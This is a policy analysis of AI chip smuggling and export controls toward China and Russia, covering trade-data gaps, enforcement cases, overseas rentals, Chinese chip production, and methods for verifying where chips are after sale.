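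Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is roughly right as a share of world supply, because 660,000 H100e was about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But it is a large addition for a country whose legal supply is so limited. Epoch AI compares it to all the computing capacity that xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time.

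### The gap in the Malaysian trade figures

Customs data offer a check that doesn't depend on detection rates or dealers' accounts. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

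Smuggling would produce such a gap if exporters in Malaysia misstated the contents or destination of their shipments and the Chinese importers declared the servers honestly. Malaysian customs officers have seized two shipments that fit the first part of this explanation. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport, worth S$16.7 million (about US$13 million), which the sender had declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026)). In October they announced another seizure, of servers falsely declared as electric components (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)). Together the two shipments were worth less than 1% of the gap.

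Several innocent causes could also make the figures differ:

| Cause | How much of the $3.2 billion it could explain |
|---|---|
| Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values don't | About $0.35 billion, even if they added 10% |
| Some goods leave in one year and arrive in the next | Less than $0.1 billion, if delivery takes two weeks and trade is steady |
| A middleman resells the goods on the way, and the importer declares the higher price | $0.3 billion to $0.6 billion, if the recorded exports sold for one and a half to two times their original price |
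| The two countries put the same goods under different product codes | Potentially most of it |
| China records where goods were made, and Malaysia records where it sends them | Potentially all of it |

The last cause is the hardest to rule out. If a Malaysian factory sells an ordinary server to a trader in Singapore, who resells it to China, Malaysia records an export to Singapore but China records an import from Malaysia. The two countries' records then disagree even though no one has lied or broken any rule.

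*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the same problem with Taiwan. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. The recording rule can also keep smuggled servers out of the Malaysian comparison. If a smuggler sends a Taiwanese server through Malaysia, China should record it as an import from Taiwan, so it would not add to the $3.2 billion.

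Another difficulty is that the product code also covers ordinary servers that need no licence for China. To tell AI servers from ordinary ones, Nanos and colleagues divide the value of China's server imports from Malaysia and Indonesia by the number of units, and get an average price of $350,000 to $450,000. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of the imports were very probably AI servers. But the average price rose sharply only in 2026, which makes the test less convincing for the 2024 and 2025 trade behind the $3.2 billion.

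Malaysia had enough chips to supply such a trade. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that the country imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors, the category that includes Nvidia's AI chips, in the first four months of 2025. But companies were building data centres there, so the imports alone are not evidence of diversion.

If the whole gap were smuggled AI servers at the prices in the Super Micro case, it would represent about 100,000 chips, or 50,000 to 70,000 if the Chinese importers declared black-market prices. Both figures are well below Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000, but Malaysia was only one route, so the trade data are consistent with that estimate. They would also be consistent with a much smaller one.

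### Smuggling in 2026

The largest figures for 2026 come from Nanos and colleagues, who find at least $11 billion of suspect trade in public statistics. At $400,000 a server and eight chips in each, that would be about 220,000 chips. If they were all as powerful as the B200, they would add 550,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025. Some of the $11 billion must be ordinary servers, so these totals are closer to an upper limit for the trade Nanos and colleagues identified. They believe even more chips reach China as re-exports from the United States.

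Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the licences available since December 2025, less than a fifth of the 220,000 chips estimated to have been smuggled.

Nanos and colleagues also say that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China, but they don't say over what period. Grunewald reports that $2.5 billion of the servers in the Super Micro case would need over 100 megawatts. At roughly that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million chips, or 2 million H100e. That is above the top of Epoch AI's interval for the end of 2025, though heavy smuggling in 2026 could account for part of the difference. The 1.5-gigawatt figure is hard to assess because it comes from supply-chain data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

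Chip smuggling may have slowed in late 2026, when Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

### What would narrow the range?

A full inventory of Megaspeed's chips, with serial numbers and locations, would improve the estimate most for the least effort. It would settle whether to include up to 111,000 H100e, and Nvidia says it has already counted the chips. The Super Micro trial, due in 2027, may reveal shipping records to replace the current guess that between half and all of the servers were smuggled.

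For Malaysia, researchers need records of individual shipments, with the number of servers, their weight and the country that sent them. They could then separate AI servers from ordinary ones and count how many Malaysian-made servers reached China through a third country. Researchers can also check reported shipments against electricity supply. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data centre capacity, so the Thai company that reportedly received the Super Micro servers would have needed a large share of that capacity to run them.

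The detection rate is harder to estimate. One could check how often journalists and prosecutors independently find the same schemes. If reporters had already written about most of the schemes that later led to charges, few large ones would probably remain hidden. This method would need care because reporters often get their leads from investigators.

CNAS recommends requiring companies to notify BIS whenever they export, re-export or transfer a controlled AI chip. Investigators could then check a buyer's stock against a complete record of what it should have. CNAS also wants chips to support checks that they are outside China. If enough owners took part, counting the chips that failed to respond would provide the first direct measure of how many are missing.

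## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

The traders who supply Russian arms factories and those who supply Chinese AI companies use much the same methods, but the goods they move and the quantities their customers need are very different.

| Feature | Chips in Russian weapons | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Price | From cents to hundreds of dollars or more | About $25,000 to $44,000 for an H100 |
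| Units sold per year | Part of a market of nearly 1 trillion chips | Millions |
| Makers | Dozens of brands | Mainly Nvidia and AMD, with TSMC as manufacturer |
| Size and weight | Thousands fit in a suitcase | Usually eight to a server of 100 kilograms or more |
| Support and spare parts | None once the weapon is built | Years of cooling, repairs and software updates |
| Resales before the end user | Often three or more, by traders the maker doesn't know | Often several, but the first buyers are few and known |
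| Civilian uses | Almost anything electronic | Mainly data centres |
| Substitutes | Often a similar part from another maker | Chinese chips, which are weaker and scarcer |
| China's role | Supplier and transit country | Destination |

AI processors are a small part of the nearly 1 trillion chips sold each year, according to a US congressional advisory commission that Gerut cites. The commission called the cheap chips that make up the rest "ubiquitous" in cars, factories, medical devices and weapons. Congress stated in its 2018 export control law that controls by one country on widely available goods are generally less effective.

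That warning applies much better to microcontrollers than to AI chips. If Texas Instruments cut off every doubtful distributor, a Russian buyer could look for a similar part from a dozen other brands. Nvidia has so few rivals that its sales policy can change the whole market.

Nvidia refuses to service diverted systems, but this probably adds to Chinese buyers' costs without stopping them. They pay up to double the normal price, which they would hardly do for servers they couldn't run.

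### The same tricks with front companies

Hong Kong's Sinno Electronics shows how little a blacklist can do against a prepared trader. BIS put the company on the Entity List in June 2022, and the US Treasury sanctioned it that September. It changed its name to Sinno Group, kept using the old name in public, and sponsored Russia's largest electronics exhibition in April 2024, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024).

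On 12 April 2023 BIS also listed Allparts and Avtex, two companies linked to Sinno. By then two more, Align and Avinex, had already been registered in Hong Kong for a week. The US Treasury thinks Sinno probably keeps a reserve list of companies.

People buying AI servers have tried the same thing, as Tommy Shad English allegedly did with his two Thai customers. But a front company that orders 750 servers for $170 million has to be far more convincing than one that orders a box of microcontrollers. The seller can reasonably ask which building will house the servers and where the electricity will come from.

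### How many chips does each buyer need?

Byrne and colleagues found 31 foreign components in a Kh-101 cruise missile in 2022. Ukraine estimated in late 2023 that Russia was making about 115 missiles a month. If every missile had 31 foreign parts, a year's output would need:

31 × 115 × 12 = 42,780 parts

That is about one part for every 23 million chips sold worldwide. The calculation is only illustrative, because 31 is an early count for one type of missile and some of the parts are not chips. A later Ukrainian list for the Kh-101 has 138 parts, some of them Russian. Using that count raises the total to about 190,000, or one part for every 5 million chips.

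Drones need more parts in total, because Russia makes many more of them. If Russia built 100,000 drones a year with 100 foreign parts in each, it would need 10 million parts, still only one for every 100,000 chips sold.

The parts also cost little. At an average of $100 each, a high estimate for such parts, 43,000 would cost $4.3 million. Russia was spending about $2.5 billion a year on semiconductors in 2023. Even if the coalition had stopped 99% of that trade, the remaining $25 million would have paid for the missile parts several times over.

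Having enough money for chips doesn't guarantee getting the right ones, however. A missile that lacks one particular signal processor can't be finished, even if the other 30 parts are in stock. Controls can therefore still delay production if they target a few parts that are hard to replace, but a general reduction in chip imports is unlikely to do so.

An AI company's needs are far larger. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put the largest training runs at hundreds of thousands of chips. Even a cluster of 50,000 H100s would fill 6,250 servers and cost about $1.8 billion at $281,000 per server, the price in the EarthMade case. The chips alone would draw 35 megawatts.

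Training a given model takes a roughly fixed number of calculations. If enforcement stopped half of the 50,000 chips, the company could train the same model in about twice the time or train a smaller one. If enforcement stopped 99% of them, the company would have 500 and need about 100 times as long. A 1% leak would therefore be almost useless for training a leading model, although it is plenty for a missile factory. Reducing the leak from 50% to 25% would halve the AI company's computing power but have little effect on the missile factory.

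This reasoning applies to large training runs. BIS also cited nuclear weapons development, intelligence work and surveillance as reasons for the October 2022 controls, and some of those uses need far fewer chips. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS found in Chinese university contracts could be enough for a research group working on weapons. For buyers like these, AI chips are about as hard to control as missile parts.

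The two cases also differ in how long the chips last. A missile destroys its chips, so the factory needs new ones every month, and closing a trade route for a few weeks can hold up production if stocks are low. A smuggled AI server keeps working for years, so closing its route slows the growth of China's computing capacity without reducing what China already has.

### Are AI chips more tempting to smuggle?

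Large profits are a better reason than high value for weight to expect that smugglers will always find a way to move AI chips. A $281,000 server that weighs a little over 100 kilograms is worth about $2,500 per kilogram, and so is a fifty-cent microcontroller that weighs perhaps a fifth of a gram. The more advanced chips in a missile are worth much more per kilogram. Smugglers can take the AI chips out of the server to save weight, but they then have to find or build another server to run them.

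The profits are a better argument. Epoch AI found mark-ups of 28% and 106% in two deals. At those rates, a smuggler would earn roughly $80,000 to $300,000 on a $281,000 server, before expenses. Prices seem to have risen since then. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips at $2.8 million.

The trade in smuggled AI chips may also be bigger than Russia's. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 was 280,000 smuggled chips. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, they would have cost $7 billion to $8.4 billion, about three times what Russia spent on all its semiconductors in a year. That much money can pay for dummy servers, false records and insiders.

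However, smuggling on this scale has not met Chinese demand. If anyone could easily bring in more servers, competition would push the price down towards the ordinary price plus freight. A large mark-up that lasts for years suggests that supply is limited and that smuggling is risky or difficult.

The high prices of AI chips also give officials and sellers more reason to look closely at shipments. According to the US Treasury, the Hong Kong company Chipgoo sent more than 6,000 shipments, worth a little over $3.6 million in total, to one Russian importer from March to December 2023. Those shipments averaged about $600 each, and those of another Hong Kong company, Beyond Center, averaged about $930.

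Moving $510 million of goods in $600 parcels would take 850,000 parcels. Super Micro's customer allegedly sent the same value to China in about 2,000 servers. No customs service can open 850,000 parcels, but officials could inspect 2,000 servers if they knew which shipments to stop. Smuggling servers is profitable enough that attempts are certain to continue, but each attempt puts much more at risk than sending a $600 parcel does.

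### AI servers for Russia

One case involves both Russian buyers and AI chips. *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) reports, based on trade records, that the Mumbai drug company Shreya Life Sciences exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia between April and August 2024. The specifications available for 998 of them listed Nvidia H100s. At eight chips per server, those 998 held about 8,000 H100s.

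Shreya began in Moscow in 1995 as a distributor of medicines, but by September 2022 it was exporting restricted servers to Russia, according to *NVIDIA AI Chips Are Ending Up in Russia via India*. Its drug sales to Russia from January 2022 to August 2024 came to about $22 million. The servers were worth $300 million, according to The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia*. That is about $270,000 each, close to the prices in the American smuggling cases.

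Two Russian companies, Main Chain and I.S, bought the servers, and the exports were legal under Indian trade rules, as Tom's Hardware's *Indian firms secretly funneled AMD, Nvidia AI GPUs to Russia* notes. The Decoder describes both as trading companies, so the export records don't identify who ran the servers.

Nover wrote in *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia* that it was unclear what the United States could do about such sales, since India is not bound by American sanctions. The United States could at least punish the company, and on 30 October 2024, three days after the Bloomberg article appeared, the US Treasury sanctioned Shreya for sending Russia hundreds of shipments of American-branded technology, including AI servers. The Treasury valued the shipments at only "tens of millions of dollars" and did not explain why its figure differed from Bloomberg's.

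The case may also help explain the surge in India's Tier 3.A exports to Russia in mid-2024 and its sudden end, which Risinger and Hilgenstock linked to American threats to banks. Shreya's recorded server exports cover almost the same months as the surge. If Shreya declared the servers under a Tier 3.A code, a few large orders could account for much of the rise, and their completion for some of the fall. The published accounts of the case don't give the customs code, so this is only a possibility.

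Shreya was a familiar kind of intermediary for Russia, a company in a neutral country with long-standing Russian customers. It delivered 8,000 H100 AI chips in five months, so the chips' size and price did not keep them from reaching Russia. But those chips amount to less than half of 1% of China's estimated computing capacity and are far too few for the largest training runs.

### Sberbank's search for chips

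Russia's own AI industry is an even closer comparison, because the country and the sanctions are the same and only the product differs. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, develops the GigaChat AI model. In May 2026 its chief executive, German Gref, told state television that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, as Bryanski reported for Reuters. Russian missile factories were still getting American chips at that point, more than four years into Western sanctions.

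Gref has called limited computing power the main reason Russian AI develops slowly. He put Russian models about six months behind Chinese ones, according to Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*, and said success now goes to companies that can run many experiments at once. Gref has an interest in getting more money for computers and in making the gap look small, so his six-month estimate may be optimistic.

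Russia imports some Western AI hardware. Its market for AI accelerators was worth 62.7 billion rubles in 2025, or about $750 million, and Nvidia-based cards made up 84% of the units, according to a Russian analysis cited in Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions, China is building its own*. The cards arrive at a premium through China, Turkey, the UAE and India, which also supply Russia with other electronics. But the most popular model was the RTX 4060, a consumer gaming card that cannot replace an H100 in a large data centre.

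The shortage is due to cost as well as sanctions. Allen Maggard, an analyst at C4ADS, told Tom's Hardware that Russia's defence industry could still afford Western chips for individual weapons but that its civilian technology companies could not. A richer country under the same sanctions might have bought many more AI servers.

Chinese chips may not solve Sberbank's problem soon. The most likely candidate is Huawei's Ascend 950 family, and Sberbank has to compete with China's largest internet companies for these chips. The Tom's Hardware article *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has alone committed $5.6 billion to one version, and that weak production at Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, limits the supply.

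Sberbank is also trying to make its own AI chips. On 30 November 2026 it presented a prototype processor that combines optics and electronics and performs more than 1 trillion operations per second, according to Kommersant's *«Сбер» разработал собственный чип для ИИ-вычислений* (2026). An H100 performs nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The two figures may count different kinds of operation, but the prototype is clearly far from replacing imported chips.

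### Renting chips abroad

An AI company can use chips that stay in another country, which a missile maker can't do because the chips have to be inside the missile. Four Chinese engineers did this by flying from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 15 hard drives each, according to *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, Tom's Hardware's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Each drive held 80 terabytes of training data, for a total of 4,800 terabytes. Sending that much over the internet would have taken a long time and might have attracted attention.

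Their employer had rented 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data centre, which probably contained about 2,400 chips. It could train its model there and take the trained model home as files, without any chips crossing the Chinese border.

Such rentals were generally legal. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), American cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to change this, Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reported. The Senate version would also cover users from Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Senator McCormick's office (2025). The bill was still before Congress at the end of July, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*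 (2026).

In August, BIS was studying how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). BIS issued its own rule in November. The legal basis for controlling rentals had been uncertain, and *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the AI think tank IAPS, argues that BIS needs the act to clarify its authority.

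Renting may have mattered more than smuggling, since ChinaTalk's estimate of the capacity rented abroad is about one and a half times Epoch AI's central estimate of the capacity smuggled. Even perfect border checks would not have reduced the rented capacity.

Governments have some advantages in controlling rentals. The chips stay in a known building, often in a country that cooperates with Washington, and the operator can disconnect a customer within minutes. But the operator has to know who the customer is. The company in the hard-drive case first signed its rental agreement through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore tightened its controls, the Malaysian data centre asked the customer to register a local company instead.

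If its servers held H100s, that rental would have been about three times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. A company could try to stay below the threshold by dividing its work among several data centres under different names. The rule counts linked data centres together, so the company would also have to hide the links.

Before the rule came out, Nvidia told cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue from customers outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. A large cloud company could still do a lot of business with Chinese customers under this limit, but it would rule out a data centre that exists mainly to serve one Chinese customer. A few days later, Chinese companies were trying to rent more capacity because they expected Washington to tighten its rules, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne,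 *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

### China's two roles

Miller's *The Impact of Semiconductor Sanctions on Russia* reports that more than 80% of the chips Russia bought in roughly the first two years of the war came directly from China. The Chinese government could have stopped much of that trade but chose to ignore it. Once a Western chip reaches a trader in Hong Kong or Shenzhen, no government along the rest of its route is likely to stop it.

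An AI server on its way to China usually passes through countries that are more willing to act against smuggling. Malaysia has seized servers, Taiwan has charged suspected smugglers, and both want to keep buying American technology. Investigators therefore have a much better chance of intervening before the servers reach China, where the government won't help and American officials can't freely inspect data centres.

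China wants AI computing power, but it also wants customers for its own chipmakers. Russia has no similar conflict and wants as many foreign chips as its arms factories can get. A day after the United States cleared the H200 for sale in January 2026, Chinese customs officers received orders to keep it out, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese policy can thus reduce legal imports of American chips, though it may also make smuggled ones more valuable.

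### Do Chinese chips make the controls futile?

Critics argue that the controls can't hold China back for long, because it will smuggle what chips it can and make the rest itself. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that China is "right behind us", though Nvidia would gain from looser controls.

Some evidence supports this view. Blablová and Rahman calculate that the best Western chips were about ten times as fast as the best Chinese ones in 2018, but about three times as fast by 2025. Huawei's Ascend 910B did 38% as many calculations per second as an H100 and cost 36% as much, so buyers got about the same computing power for their money. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of these chips in 2024 and is aiming for 750,000 of its newer Ascend 950PR in 2026.

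Some of these "Chinese" chips depended on evasion too. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese company Sophgo after finding TSMC-made chips inside a Huawei processor, Nover reported. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC had made more than 2 million processor dies, the central part of the Ascend 910B, for Huawei's shell companies. If all of them had become working chips, they would have matched about 760,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggled AI chips through 2025. Monitoring finished servers is not enough if front companies can order chips from the factory.

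Blablová and Rahman nevertheless expected China to remain at least one generation behind. Fewer than half of the chips SMIC made on its 7-nanometre process reportedly worked, compared with about 90% at TSMC. Huawei's programming software was newer than Nvidia's and crashed more often. Developers had used Western hardware to train more than 90% of 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024. Huawei had trained models on its own chips, but used only several thousand at a time.

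Their analysis dates from July 2025, and Huawei has since expanded its production plans. But in May 2026, Bryanski reported that Huawei's Ascend 950 still trailed Nvidia's H200 in quality, and the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip.

Sources also disagree about whether the controls caused China's drive to make its own chips. Tom's Hardware suggests that Western policy may have helped create the Chinese-Russian technology bloc it was meant to prevent. Mishel Kondi of C4ADS disagrees about the cause, noting that Beijing announced its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, long before the AI chip controls. She adds that greater access to advanced chips could speed up China's effort. She thinks the controls have caused China real difficulties but that it is too early to call them a success or a failure. If she is right about Beijing's aims, selling China more Nvidia chips would not persuade it to stop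 developing its own.

The actions of Chinese companies are the strongest evidence that the chip controls are not futile. They pay smugglers large mark-ups, fly hard drives to Malaysia and compete for rented servers, which they would have little reason to do if they could buy enough good chips at home. American companies had also applied to sell them 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, about 12 times Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled in 2025. Some applications may have overlapped or exceeded real demand, but the difference is very large.

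Chinese production could still supply a good part of China's computing power. DeepSeek found that Huawei's earlier Ascend 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100. If the 950PR matched that, 750,000 of them would equal 450,000 H100s, nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during 2025. Smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips all add to China's total, so the controls will have less effect as Huawei's output grows, even if smuggling stays the same.

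Russian missile makers gain little from a faster American microcontroller if a Chinese one can steer the missile. AI companies can always use more speed, but they don't need the best chips for every job. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to run trained models on Huawei's Ascend chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Using Ascend chips to answer users' questions can therefore free Nvidia chips to train the next model.

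## Can AI chips be located and checked after sale?

A chipmaker has almost no way to find a microcontroller after a distributor has sold it. The part often has no serial number, and nobody can contact it once it is inside a missile. An AI chip has a serial number and its own secret digital key. It needs a building with a large power supply and usually runs on a network, so the maker or an inspector can check on it for years after the sale.

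Governments have barely used these advantages. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS could not reliably tell where chips end up after the first export. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked for methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. Six of their ten methods concern where the chips are.

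| Method | What the checker does | Effectiveness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Traces a sample of chips through invoices, shipping records and warehouse receipts | Low |
| On-site inspection | Visits the data centre and compares serial numbers with records | High |
| Fixed cameras | Watches the servers over a secure video link | Medium |
| Guided video tour | Directs an employee who walks through the building with a camera | Medium |
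| Random return request | Asks the owner to send in a particular chip at short notice | High |
| Signal delay | Measures how quickly a chip answers a server in a known place | High |

The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgements and do not come from tests.

### A register of chips

Inspectors need to know which chips should be in a building before they can tell whether any are missing. BIS has the quantities in licence applications and export filings, but those show what a buyer has received over time, not what it has now. Data centres that BIS has approved in advance must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but most other buyers don't have to.

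Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to set up a central register of chips' serial numbers and owners. The notices of exports and resales that CNAS recommended in 2025 could supply much of its information. BIS could then compare a seller's account with the buyer's, notice when two companies claim the same chip, and choose chips at random for closer checks. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to track chips by having employees follow a production run from the factory to its destination, which was expensive and open to abuse.

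The main burden of a register would be the reporting. A few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, could probably do this easily, but they sell to many small resellers around the world. BIS would also need help from foreign governments to examine the records of resellers abroad.

A smuggler can also file a false report or forge the invoices and receipts supporting it. The register would still be useful because if a company claims to have 2,000 chips in a Malaysian warehouse, someone can check whether they are there.

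### What inspectors can miss

The simplest check is to visit the warehouse, but the Super Micro case shows how a visit can fail. In August 2025 the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at its Southeast Asian customer, according to EconoTimes, but prosecutors allege that the team had been shown dummy servers. Fortune (2026) reported that the defendants allegedly reused the dummies to deceive Commerce Department inspectors.

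If the allegations are true, two inspections failed to detect that servers worth roughly half a billion dollars were missing. The second inspection added little assurance because the replicas and their labels could pass the same kind of check again.

Inspectors could have learned much more by switching on some of the servers. If all of them were dummies, starting one would have been enough to find out. If only a tenth were, starting 30 at random would have given about a 96% chance of finding at least one dummy (1 − 0.9³⁰). Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether equipment works and examining labels for tampering. They also note that a powered-on chip can use its secret key to prove its identity, which is much harder to fake than a sticker. Starting a server in a warehouse requires a technician and a suitable power supply, a small expense for a shipment of this size.

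Even without such tests, visits take a lot of labour, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and for cases where another check has found a problem.

### Inspections by video

Auditors can inspect a building by video instead of traveling to it, either by watching through fixed cameras or by directing an employee who carries a camera through the building. Arms inspectors have used similar equipment. In Iraq, a United Nations commission installed remote-controlled cameras at stands for testing missile engines, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material with cameras whose housings reveal tampering.

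The data centre could send false footage, since AI can now generate convincing video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest unpredictable requests, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just supplied. They also want fixed cameras to film each other, so that anyone who interferes with one appears on another.

An authentic video can still show a fake server, so the auditor would also need to see the server running and get proof of identity from its chips.

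Cameras also cover only the buildings where they are installed. The atomic energy agency's early inspections focused on particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Similarly, a company could show auditors a compliant data centre while sending chips from another order to China.

### Asking for a chip back

BIS could ask owners to send in some of their chips for inspection, instead of inspecting them on site. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, an owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check its identity and return it. These offices would need secure storage and trained staff, so the programme could start in a few places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

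Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would hardly disrupt data centres, which already replace faulty chips. At one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 AI chips, technicians replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 2,000 would need nine replacements a year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare chip.

The burden of return requests grows as the diversion BIS wants to detect gets smaller. Suppose that a company has secretly sold half of its 2,000 chips. A request for two chips at random has a 75% chance of including a missing one. If the company has sold only 5%, that chance falls to about 10%. BIS would need to ask for about 50 chips to raise it to 92%, which is more than five times the normal number of replacements in a year.

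The deadline is also less strict than it looks, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier, whose records would make it harder to hide where the package came from.

### Timing the answer

Timing a chip's answer avoids moving either the chip or the inspector. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes how a test server in a known place sends the chip a message and measures the time until the answer arrives. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

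maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. Suppose a chip that should be near Kuala Lumpur answers a server in the city in 10 milliseconds. That time includes the trip there and back, so at the speed of light in fibre the chip can be at most 1,000 km away. Even at the vacuum speed, it must be within 1,500 km.

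Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least 16.7 milliseconds to respond to a signal from Kuala Lumpur, however good its connection. The chip responds too quickly to be in Shenzhen or anywhere else on the Chinese mainland, the nearest part of which is about 2,000 km away.

The test gets harder as the distance to the forbidden territory shrinks. The last two distances in this table are IAPS's estimates.

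| Test server | Place to rule out | Distance | Time limit at fibre speed | Time limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | Shenzhen | 2,500 km | 25 ms | 16.7 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

GPS is a poor way to locate chips, even though it can be accurate to a few metres, because its signals are weak inside data centres and researchers have built a device for about $200 that can fake them. Delay measurements are far less precise, but an export control officer mainly needs to know whether a chip is in China.

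### Fibre or vacuum?

Using the fibre speed gives a smaller circle, so more honest owners can prove that their chips are outside China. But a smuggler might send signals faster than this, for example by using a radio or laser link for part of the route. Using the vacuum speed rules this out and makes the test stricter.

IAPS gives an example with a chip in Tokyo and a test server in Osaka. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, which puts the chip within 933 km of the server if the signal travels at fibre speed. If it could travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be about 1,400 km. That is just far enough to include Shanghai, so the chip's owner could no longer prove that it is outside China.

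After a moderate amount of experimenting with real internet connections, IAPS expected that assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum might leave more than half of honestly reported chips without proof of their location. A test server in Tokyo would solve the problem in this example. Regulators therefore need more servers close to large data centres, especially in countries near China.

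They can probably afford the servers. IAPS thought a few dozen would be enough for the whole world, at $1,500 to $3,000 each plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Avellar and Grunewald give a higher figure for the network, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the chip software. At the price in the EarthMade case, $12.5 million would buy only about 45 AI servers.

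### What a slow answer means

A fast answer proves that a chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the traffic took an indirect route or waited in a queue, as internet traffic often does. In measurements that IAPS cites, a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, while one from Seoul to Bratislava, about nine times as far, averaged 349.

If a chip supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur takes 40 milliseconds to respond, it could be in Shenzhen or across the street from the server on a bad connection. The server can repeat the test. Delays can only make a chip look further away than it is, so one fast response outweighs any number of slow ones.

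If all of a chip's responses are slow, investigators have reason to make inquiries. They have a stronger reason if the chip used to respond in 3 milliseconds and now always takes 40, though the data centre may just have changed its internet provider.

Many discussions of fake delays concern a harder problem, working out where a chip is without knowing in advance where to look. IAPS cites research in which attackers slowed signals down to move a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Slowing signals down doesn't help someone who has to prove that a chip is close to a server in Kuala Lumpur.

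A bigger weakness of delay tests is that some chips don't respond at all. These chips may be in storage, broken or on a private network, or they may be in China. The servers in the Super Micro case were supposedly in a warehouse, so a delay test would not have worked on them until somebody connected them to a network.

In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments at high risk of diversion, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Officials can follow a suspicious order in transit with such devices, but monitoring every chip this way for years is not practical.

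### Which chip answered?

A quick reply helps locate a chip only if it comes from that chip. A smuggler could send the chip to Shenzhen and leave an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to reply in its place, so each reply has to include proof of the chip's identity.

The chip does this with a secret key stored inside it. The test server sends a new random number, and the chip signs it with the key. The server can check the signature without knowing the key. Because the number is different every time, nobody can reuse an old answer.

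The test locates the key rather than the chip itself, so if someone copied the key out of the chip, a computer in Kuala Lumpur could pass the test while the chip was used in China. The method is only as secure as the hardware that protects the key. IAPS thinks that existing Nvidia chips have security features that could protect it well enough, and Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the method has worked on H100s.

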